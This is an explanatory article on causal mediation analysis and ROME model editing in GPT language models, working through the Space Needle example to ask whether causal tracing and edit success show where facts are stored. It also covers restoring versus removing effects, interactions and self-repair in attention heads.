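# Causal mediation analysis and rank-one model editing in language models: what their results show about where facts are stored

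## Facts, layers and three meanings of "where"

Causal mediation analysis and rank-one model editing (ROME) are two methods for studying how a language model produces factual statements. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. In causal mediation analysis, an experimenter changes some of the numbers the network computes while producing an answer and measures how the answer changes. In ROME, the experimenter changes one of the network's weight matrices, so the model gives a different answer from then on.

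Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined causal mediation analysis and rank-one model editing to study where a language model stores its facts. They concluded that GPT models store them in the feed-forward modules of their middle layers. Their main test cases were GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion), both far smaller than current systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still describe factual retrieval as something feed-forward modules often do, and they cite the 2022 paper for it. Their description therefore partly repeats the 2022 conclusion and isn't separate support for it.

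The expected continuation of the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" is "Seattle". Together they express a *fact triple* (s, r, o), made of a subject, a relation and an object: (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies s and r in ordinary words, and the experimenter measures the probability the model gives to o. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" expresses the same s and r in different words, and a model could complete one prompt correctly and the other incorrectly. Showing how the model processes one of these sentences is not enough to show where it stores the fact, because a claim about storage has to cover both wordings.

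### From the prompt to "Seattle"

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's tokeniser cuts this prompt into seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL), each of which computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the *residual stream* and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate but which does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

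Two modules in each layer do the adding. For a single token, the rule is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where l is the number of the layer, h(l) is the residual stream after that layer, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention module and m(l) is the output of its MLP module (short for multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part). Applying the rule over and over gives

h(l) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(l) + m(l)

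so the vector at any depth is the initial one plus everything that the layers so far have added. This matters later on. If an experimenter finds that the vector after layer 15 is important for the answer, the finding covers the joint output of fifteen layers, and it takes further work to say which of them contributed the important part.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token, "downtown" in the example, into probabilities for the next token. Information computed at the tokens of "Space Needle" can affect that prediction only if attention moves it to "downtown". An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each available token and adds a transformed, weighted mixture of those tokens' vectors to the current token's vector. In GPT models, the available tokens are the current one and those before it.

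The token "le" is the *last subject token*, the earliest point at which the network can have the whole name together. The fragment alone doesn't suggest a tower in Seattle, so attention first has to bring in "Space" and "Need". Because of the one-way rule, the network processes "le" without access to "is in downtown", which comes later. What the middle layers do at "le" therefore can't depend on the fact that the prompt asks for a city. At most they can supply general information about the Space Needle, including its city, and later computation at "downtown" has to select from that information.

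The MLP module, by contrast, moves nothing between tokens. It processes each token's vector separately, using two weight matrices that Meng and colleagues write as W_fc and W_proj:

m(l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( h(l−1) + a(l) ) )

The formula first applies its innermost function, γ, which rescales the incoming vector. W_fc then expands the vector, typically to four times its length, and the entries of the longer vector are the module's neurons. Next, σ suppresses the negative entries, which leaves a pattern of more and less active neurons. Finally, W_proj maps this pattern back to the width of the residual stream. Each neuron has its own column in W_proj, and the output m(l) is the sum of these columns, each weighted by its neuron's activity. It is therefore natural to think of the module as a lookup table in which the pattern of neurons identifies the input and W_proj, the matrix that ROME edits,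 determines the output.

Some models don't follow this formula exactly. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP input is h(l−1) without a(l). Barez and colleagues list larger differences in newer models. Llama 3 has gated MLPs, in which a third matrix helps control what passes through. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs and sends a given token through only a few of them, so "the MLP at layer 17" doesn't refer to a single pair of matrices.

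### Activations and weights

These formulas contain two kinds of numbers, and much of the later dispute depends on distinguishing them. The matrices W_fc and W_proj consist of *weights*, which are set during training and then stay the same for every token of every prompt. The vectors h(l), a(l) and m(l) are *activations*, which the network computes anew for each input and discards afterwards. For example, the vector m(17) at the token "le" in "Space Needle" exists only while the model is processing that text.

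To intervene on an activation, the experimenter runs the model, replaces the vector at a chosen layer and token with another one, lets the remaining layers compute from the altered state, and compares the probability of "Seattle" with what it was before. The change affects only that run. An intervention on a weight alters the matrix itself, so it applies to every later prompt. If someone changes W_proj at layer 17 so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, the model still uses the same matrix to process text about the Eiffel Tower, Pike Place Market and everything unrelated to landmarks. A test of a weight edit therefore has to include other wordings and other subjects, while a test of an activation intervention can use a single sentence.

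An activation also depends on more than the weights in its own layer. Layer 17's matrices compute the vector m(17) at "le" from an input that depends on all the layers below. If m(17) is decisive for "Seattle", W_proj at layer 17 may have supplied the city. Or the input may already have contained the city in another form, and layer 17 only converted it into one that later attention heads could use. The activation is equally important in both cases, but different weights hold the fact.

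### The argument under examination

Meng and colleagues reach their conclusion in three steps, starting with causal tracing. They garble the subject's name, then restore single activations from the undamaged run to see which ones bring back the answer. Two regions stand out. One is in the last layers at the final token, just before the model outputs its prediction, and they call it unsurprising. The other is in the middle layers at the last subject token, where the MLP modules seem to account for most of the effect.

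The hypothesis for the second region is that each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes a subject and outputs a vector that carries remembered properties of that subject. These outputs would add up in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers would copy the sum to the final token. For the Space Needle, the middle MLPs would add the city at "le", and later attention would carry it to "downtown". The hypothesis also includes the unusually strong claim that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, which makes it possible to test a single layer.

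In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", Meng et al. test their account of where facts are stored by rewriting W_proj in one middle layer to associate the Space Needle with Paris. They reason that if the new fact carries over to other wordings and leaves neighbouring subjects unchanged, they have understood the mechanism. They also try the edit at other layers and tokens, and they take its success at the location identified by tracing as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

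This argument is reasonable because the hypothesis predicts the result of a different kind of intervention, and the prediction could have failed. But it needs two assumptions that the experiments don't establish. Predicting that an edit should work where a fact is stored assumes that the place where a model stores a fact is the right place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues identify this assumption as the motivation for earlier work on editing methods. Concluding from a successful edit that the fact was stored there assumes the converse, that an edit succeeds only where the fact already was. Neither assumption implies the other, and the converse looks less plausible, because an edit might change a model's output without changing the stored fact, just as a mail-forwarding order changes where a person's letters arrive without changing anyone's address book.

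The architecture also suggests a rival explanation for why the middle layers at "le" might be a good place to edit. In the lowest layers, attention may not yet have combined "Space", "Need" and "le", so an edit there could not use the complete name. In the highest layers, too few attention modules remain to carry a new city over to "downtown". Edits could therefore work best in the middle layers regardless of where training had stored the original fact. The strength of the confirmation depends on whether the experiments can distinguish this explanation from storage.

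An explanation based on causal tracing may also capture one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of the claim, based on causal tracing, that a certain MLP retrieves knowledge about Paris.

### Three things "where" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "where" is ambiguous. "The model keeps the fact in the middle layers" can mean at least three different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

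*Representational localisation* means that the information can be read from a small set of units. A researcher might train a simple classifier to predict a landmark's city from the vector at its last token, then test it on landmarks left out of training. If the classifier does well using only a few units, the city can be read from those units. It may be just as readable elsewhere, so claiming that the fact is mostly in those units also requires comparing them with other sets of the same size.

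*Causal localisation* means that changing a small set of units during a run changes the model's behaviour in a specific way. Researchers who claim it should state which change they made, because recovering the output "Seattle" by repairing a vector is a different finding from losing it by damaging the vector.

*Editable localisation* means that changing a small region of the weights changes the fact across different wordings without disturbing unrelated facts. To show that one region is special, a researcher has to try the same editing method on other regions, with the same limit on how much the weights can change.

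The Space Needle example shows how each of these could hold alone. Suppose that a classifier can read "Seattle" from the vector at "le" after layer 40, but every attention head that copies anything from "le" to "downtown" is below layer 40. The information arrives too late to be used. The fact is localised there only in the representational sense, because overwriting the vector doesn't change the answer, and neither does any edit to layer 40 that takes effect only at "le".

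A purely causal case would arise if a middle MLP added the same marker to every landmark, something like "this is the end of a famous building's name", and a later attention head collected information from "le" only when the marker was present. Removing the marker would then remove the answer "Seattle", and restoring it would bring the answer back. But nobody could read the city from the marker, because the Eiffel Tower gets the same one. Changing the weights that produce the marker would disrupt recall for every landmark and would not make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. An editor might still make the model answer "Paris" by adding something new to the same matrix, but that would be a case of the next kind.

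Suppose, finally, that dozens of layers each push the output towards "Seattle", but so weakly that no small group of units reveals the city and no single layer makes a noticeable difference. Someone then edits one matrix to push strongly towards "Paris" whenever the incoming vector resembles the one for the Space Needle. The model now answers "Paris" however the question is worded, and its answers about the Eiffel Tower and Pike Place Market don't change. The edit passes every test of editing, although the chosen matrix had no special part in the original fact and all the old pushes towards "Seattle" are still in the weights.

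"Small" needs a unit of measurement in all three definitions, and the units differ. A single residual-stream vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, while a single W_proj matrix has 6,400 × 1,600, or about ten million. A causal claim about one vector and an editability claim about one matrix therefore concern objects of different kinds and very different sizes, even though both may sound like claims about a single spot in the network. Size also depends on whether a fact is described in terms of neurons or directions. As Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, while a concept may correspond to a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. The Space Needle's city could thus be represented by a single direction that is spread across many neurons.

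Causal tracing provides evidence of causal localisation, and a successful ROME edit provides evidence of editable localisation. The hypothesis that connects them is about storage, meaning which weights produce the model's answer "Seattle" before any edit. None of the three definitions describes storage in this sense.

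## Indirect effects and how they are computed in a network

To show that one part of a network is causally important for an answer, a researcher has to measure how much of the prompt's effect on the answer passes through that part. Statisticians defined this kind of quantity, called the *indirect effect*, for medical studies long before anyone applied it to language models. It is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that passes through a *mediator*, a variable that the cause changes and that then changes the outcome.

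### From patients to networks

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) builds on work James Robins and Sander Greenland published in 1992. Its example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The *total effect* of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it, with whatever aspirin the patients take in each case. The *natural direct effect* is the change in recovery if a patient were given the drug but took the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. The *natural indirect effect* is the change in recovery if the patient were not given the drug but took the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. This isolates the effect of the extra aspirin.

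A researcher can isolate a drug's direct effect by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin, the mediator. The indirect effect cannot be isolated this way, because no variable can be held constant to stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl therefore defines it by leaving the drug out and changing only the aspirin dose.

The natural direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and each medicine works only in combination with the other. The direct effect is that of the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is that of aspirin without the drug, so both are zero. The total effect is not zero, because a patient on the drug also takes aspirin and recovers.

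Nobody can observe the natural effects in a single patient. A researcher can see how much aspirin an untreated patient took, but can't see how much the same patient would have taken on the drug without giving them the drug, which would make them no longer untreated. As Pearl notes, Robins and Greenland had already pointed out that researchers would have to test the same people twice, and that randomising them into two groups doesn't solve the problem.

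Researchers can still estimate an average for a population if they make further assumptions, which *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) sets out. One is that no unmeasured factor influences both aspirin use and recovery. If severe pain makes patients take more aspirin and also slows their recovery, aspirin will look harmful unless the researchers recorded the pain. Another assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug is statistically independent of how well that patient would recover without the drug. No data can test this, because no data set contains both for the same person.

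A trained network computes the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt, apart from rounding, so experimenters can observe the same case under every treatment, which they can't do with a patient in a medical trial. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method to research on language models, describes this as its major advantage there. Experimenters save an activation from one run, insert it into another and record the output, so they can measure the indirect effect for a given prompt instead of estimating it.

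### Four forward passes

In this example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the mediator is the output of one middle-layer MLP at the last subject token. In the corrupted run, the experimenter alters the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts the correct answer. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Run | Prompt | Mediator's value | Probability of "Seattle" |
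|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 0.9 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0.1 |
| Restored | corrupted | clean | 0.5 |
| Removed | clean | corrupted | 0.8 |

Let Y(p, m) be the probability of "Seattle" when the network processes prompt p and the mediator has the value it takes on prompt m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

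restoring effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

removing effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

A researcher would report that half of the total effect passes through this MLP if they only used restoration, but an eighth if they only used removal. Both results are correct, and they differ because the rest of the network is in a different state in each measurement.

The remaining comparison gives the *pure direct effect*, which is what the clean name contributes while the mediator stays in its corrupted state:

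pure direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

"Direct" is a slightly misleading word here. It covers every route that bypasses the chosen MLP, including all the other MLPs and attention heads.

Adding the restoring effect to the pure direct effect gives 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, which is 0.3 more than the total. The difference is the *interaction*:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0) = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.3

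With the interaction included, the effects add up to the total: 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.8. The interaction also equals the removing effect minus the restoring effect, 0.1 − 0.4, so it measures how much the mediator's contribution changes when the rest of the network goes from its corrupted to its clean state. Here the contribution shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. The MLP can bring back much of the answer on its own, but the rest of the network does almost as well without it, as one would expect from redundancy. Similarly, in a room with two lamps, each lamp makes a larger difference when the other is off. The patient who needs both medicines is the opposite case, with an interaction of +1 if recovery counts as 1.

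A negative interaction can also arise because a probability can't exceed 1, which leaves a mediator little room to add anything once other components have raised the probability to 0.8. One way to check is to repeat the calculation on a scale without a ceiling. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the restoring effect is about 2.2, the removing effect 0.8 and the interaction −1.4, so the overlap remains. In plain odds, p/(1 − p), the four runs give 9, 0.11, 1 and 4, and the interaction is about +4.1. On this scale, the mediator and the rest of the network appear to strengthen each other. A claim that components are redundant or cooperative should therefore include the scale on which it holds.

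### Two quantities with one name

The restoring effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as the reference. The input stays at its reference value and only the mediator changes. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) calls this the "natural (or pure) indirect effect". But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in which only "pure indirect effect" refers to Pearl's quantity. It uses "natural indirect effect" for the removing effect, which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Some medical papers also do this, including *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*. In the example above, one author could therefore correctly report a natural indirect effect of 0.4 and another 0.1.

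Causal tracing restores activations, so it measures the pure effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that interaction enters the result when the experimenter removes a component but not when the experimenter restores one, so their claim that interaction has been present in every study of this type is too broad.

Daniel and colleagues use less confusing terms, with a "pure" and a "total" version of both the direct and the indirect effect. The total effect equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect (0.7 + 0.1 in the example), and also the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect (0.4 + 0.4). The choice between these sums only determines whether the interaction is counted as direct or indirect, and Daniel and colleagues consider it somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. It is clearest to say whether a number came from restoring or removing.

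### What the experimenter still has to choose

An experimenter who can run every counterfactual still has to choose which ones to run. A mediator can be anything from a single number to a whole layer, and a large enough mediator trivially carries the entire effect. For example, restoring the residual stream after some layer at every token makes the rest of the computation identical to the clean run, and so recovers the full effect. Mediators can also lie on the same path. If an MLP adds the city at "le" and a later attention head copies it to "downtown", restoring either one could recover the same 0.4, and adding the two effects would count one route twice.

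The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because an indirect effect always concerns the difference between two particular inputs. If the experimenter replaces "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower", another landmark, a component that only marks the end of a landmark's name would have nearly the same value in both runs, and exchanging the values would change almost nothing. If the experimenter instead turns the name into noise, the marker disappears too, and restoring it might bring back part of the answer.

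Finally, someone has to choose the output measure, which can reverse the sign of an interaction, as the odds calculation showed.

### Gender bias and grammar

Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigns about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For an indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, set one mediator to its value from the "man" run and compute the same proportional change. Neither sentence is damaged, so whether this counts as restoring or removing is a matter of labelling. Their measure matches Pearl's definition because they treat the "nurse" sentence as the reference.

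The test used 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions, on five sizes of GPT-2 with between 82 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The average total effect ranged from 97 to 225. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 small it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training. The mediators were neurons, which here means single entries of the vector at the profession word after a given layer, not the hidden entries inside an MLP.

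For attention heads, they used a different data set, Winobias, with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The possible continuations were "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and exchanged the attention weights of individual heads. Total effects were much smaller here, from 0.12 in the smallest model to 1.05 in GPT-2 XL.

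In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144 at once. The first six heads that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so a selection that leaves them out needs fewer heads to match the effect of all 144.

About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all neurons together, and more than half of those were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. Gender bias therefore seems to be at the bottom of the network when measured by neurons, but in the middle when measured by heads. The two tests used different sentences, which may explain some of the difference, but the choice of mediator probably explains more. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" would be the same as changing the word in the prompt, so large effects at the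 bottom are expected and are only weak evidence of where the model links professions with gender.

In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects add up to 4.0, while intervening on all of them together has an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify each other, but a measure based on ratios would produce such a gap even if no neuron amplified another. For example, if each of ten components multiplies the ratio by 1.6 regardless of what the others do, each has an effect of 0.6 and the sum is 6, but all ten together have an effect of 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. Vig and colleagues also recomputed the total effects and the maps of indirect effects with three other measures and found the same broad pattern, though the effects were somewhat less concentrated in absolute terms. This supports their finding that a few components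 matter most, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the sum and the joint effect is real amplification.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured the change in the model's preference between verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". They tested six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. For structures where the subject is right next to its verb, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender bias. Larger models didn't consistently have larger effects, and their agreement mechanism was more spread out across layers.

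Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. They also found that sentences with similar syntax rely on similar sets of neurons. The same correct output can therefore depend on different components in different sentences. Their results for attention heads showed no consistent pattern, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the extent to which constructions share heads as largely unexplored.

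Both studies located a behaviour that applies to many words, rather than a single fact such as which city the Space Needle is in. A component that makes verbs agree with their subjects has to work for "athlete", "farmer" and every other noun, so a large effect there doesn't show where the network stores information specific to one of them.

### When restoring and removing rank components differently

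The choice of operation matters little when the interaction is small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how much it matters in practice by ranking all of a model's attention heads by each operation and correlating the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and 0.603 for gender bias.

The lowest values came from two other tasks. In *indirect object identification*, the model has to complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919. When it contained new names and none of them was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. The other task asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, and the correlation was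 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These figures need careful interpretation because a rank correlation over all heads gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter. But individual heads near the top of the rankings also change rank considerably.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula that explains the pattern:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the mediator's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the mediator. H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output measure. If that function were linear, H̄ would be zero and restoring and removing would always agree. In real networks, they roughly agree when the two prompts are so similar that the activations barely change. Swapping a singular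 noun for its plural, or "she" for "he", is a small change of this kind, which would explain why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads nearly added up to the total. Replacing a subject's name or covering it with noise is a larger change, so interactions are likely to matter more for facts, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues didn't test factual recall.

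Three heads from the name task show how large the disagreement can be. The unit is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Restoring | Interaction | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies a name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L8H6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 |
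| L5H5 | helps detect that a name is repeated | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads when the experimenters restore it and twelfth when they remove it. L8H6 ranks 133rd when restored and first when removed. Its near-zero restoring effect makes sense because L8H6 steers later heads away from one name, which can't help when the corrupted prompt contains neither original name and the right one isn't there to copy. A study that only restores components, as causal tracing does, is likely to overlook those that work only together with others. Relying only on removal is likely to underrate components for which the network has a substitute.

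The choice of corrupted prompt has a large effect here too. L5H5 ranks second by removal when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, but drops out of the top 26 when the prompt only swaps the names. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so L5H5 does much the same thing in both runs.

The average restoring effect also hides a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as important for the task, the effect varies between prompts by more than the size of its average. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr has compiled from known algorithms, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method could therefore do well on these models and still give misleading rankings on a trained one.

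In medicine, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction can carry important clinical information, although statisticians often treat it as a nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of networks. This is sensible because measuring the interaction takes only four forward passes per prompt and shows where a single ranking would mislead. However, it can't identify the other components involved.

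### Backup components and self-repair

In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small performs the name task and found that three heads, which they called name movers, do most of the copying. When they disabled all three together, other heads that had seemed unimportant began to contribute. They called these backup name movers, and would have missed them if they had removed one head at a time, because the backups contribute little while the main heads work.

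McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call such compensation *self-repair* and use a toy model to separate it from a different process that can look the same. In the toy model, a component passes on the input u as its own output x, and a second component then adds f(x, u):

y = x + f(x, u)

The experimenter sets x to 0 and finds that y doesn't change. One explanation is *erasure*, where f = −x, so the second component cancels whatever the first one adds and y is always 0. The other is *self-repair*, where f is 0 when x equals u, and f equals u otherwise. The second component then acts only when something interferes with the first, and y is u with or without the intervention. McGrath and colleagues report that these simple circuits describe what they observed in real language models surprisingly well.

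Removing x does not distinguish erasure from self-repair, but comparing the four runs from the Space Needle example does. Suppose u is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Under erasure, y is 0 in all four runs, so every effect is zero. Under self-repair, y is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Restoring x in the corrupted run raises y to 1, while removing it from the clean run leaves y at 1. The restoring effect is therefore 1, the removing effect is 0 and the interaction is −1. This is a more extreme version of the pattern for "Seattle".

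Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that a negative interaction doesn't always indicate a backup. They measured how the effect of removing each backup head changes once the three name movers are gone. For L10H2, the effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a real backup. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which Wang and colleagues had classified as backups that behave like name movers, all have negative interactions, and removing them has about the same effect with or without the name movers. Their contributions seem to overlap with something other than the name movers.

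Compensation can also happen without another head taking over the copying. L10H7 normally works against the right answer, so removing it from the intact model raises the score difference by 1.25. Once the name movers are gone, L10H7 helps slightly instead, and removing it lowers the score difference by 0.27. The model therefore recovers part of what it loses with the name movers because L10H7 no longer works against the right answer. The effect of a whole group of heads can also change sign. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the score difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

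MLPs can overlap in this way as well. In the task about years, removing the layer 1 MLP from GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 expected if they worked independently. Each therefore partly makes up for the loss of the other, and tests of one MLP at a time understate how much the pair matters. The same could be true of MLPs that contribute to a fact, which also limits what a single effect can show about storage.

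Finding such overlaps requires joint interventions, and their number grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, not counting larger groups or the MLPs. Dividing up the total effect also gets harder as mediators are added. With only two mediators, where the earlier one can influence the later, Daniel and colleagues count 24 valid ways to split the total effect among the possible paths, and GPT-2 XL has 48 MLPs at every token.

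## Causal tracing and the middle-layer result

*Causal tracing* is the restoring experiment that Meng and colleagues used to look for facts in GPT models. Repeating it for every token and layer produces a map of the prompt, and they base their claim about storage on the map's middle-layer region.

### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the experimenter saves the residual-stream vector at every token after every layer.

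The corrupted run uses the same words, but the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before they enter the first layer. Each number in the noise comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, the vectors it first assigns to tokens. This hides most of the difference between one name and another. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the model may still predict a city name, but it has little information about which building the sentence concerns.

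The restored run starts from the same noisy vectors. At one chosen token and layer, the experimenter overwrites the corrupted vector with the clean one and lets the model finish. The later layers then compute from one clean vector surrounded by corrupted ones. For the vector at token i after layer l, the indirect effect is

IE(i, l) = P(o | corrupted run with clean h(l) at token i) − P(o | corrupted run)

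where P(o) is the probability of the correct object, here "Seattle". The total effect is the same difference with the clean run in place of the restored one. Seven tokens and 48 layers make 336 restored runs for this prompt alone, and Meng and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten samples of noise.

### The map of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. To find them, they let the model continue prompts about known facts and kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word. The average probability of the right object is 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6%, meaning percentage points of probability. The main indirect effects, in the same unit, are:

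| What the experimenter restores | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8.0 |

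Restoring a single vector at the last subject token recovers nearly half of the total effect in an otherwise corrupted run. The effect at the late site, the last token of the prompt, is less surprising because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there. Restoring that vector fully restores the prediction, and restoring vectors from slightly earlier layers at the same token should do almost as well.

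These averages are less exact than they look. An appendix to the same paper gives the peak for a single vector as a rise from 8.47% to 15.0%, which is 6.5 points rather than 8.7. The best layer also varies between facts, and choosing the best vector at the last subject token separately for each statement raises the average gain to about 11 points.

The separate figures for MLP and attention modules are more informative about the role of the MLP modules than the residual-stream peak is. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recover about four times as much as the attention outputs. As with editing, the middle layers could be the best place to intervene in the residual stream whatever the MLP modules do, because the model has not finished putting together the subject's name in the layers below, and little attention remains in the layers above to pass on the change.

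But the MLP modules computed those outputs in the clean run, from clean inputs, so restoring them also brings back the results of earlier computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If an experimenter replaces both words with random ones, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace". A map made by restoration therefore shows only the neuron, even though the circuit can't work without the head.

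### Freezing the MLP modules

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP modules at the last subject token perform a necessary computation or only pass on a result. They first recorded each module's output there in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean residual-stream vector at a given layer, as before, but forced all later MLP modules at that token to produce their recorded outputs. The clean vector could still influence the answer through attention, but those modules could no longer process it.

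When the MLP modules are frozen, restoring a vector in the lowest layers loses its effect, while restoring one in the higher layers works almost as well as before. Freezing the attention modules at the token instead produces no such difference between lower and higher layers.

In the lower layers, a clean vector at "le" identifies the Space Needle but isn't enough for the answer until the MLP modules have processed it. Further up, the vector already contains what later attention modules need. So somewhere in between, MLP modules turn information about the subject's identity into information that helps produce "Seattle", which restoring outputs could not show. That information could be the city itself, as the storage account requires, or a fuller description of the building from which later modules derive the city.

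The frozen modules also add outputs that the model computed from noised input, and a vector restored at layer 5 encounters many more of these than one restored at layer 30. Some of the loss in the lower layers may therefore come from accumulated interference. The comparison with frozen attention makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because freezing attention adds just as many corrupted outputs. However, the comparison would rule it out only if attention and MLP outputs at this token were about equally large. A useful second test would be to replace the frozen outputs with each module's average output over many texts, an established alternative that Heimersheim and Nanda also describe.

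### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesise that the model recalls a fact in the MLP modules of its middle layers, when it processes the last token of the subject's name. They call this the *localised factual association hypothesis*.

They also conjecture that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP modules. They base this on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that swapping layers of a transformer changes its behaviour very little.

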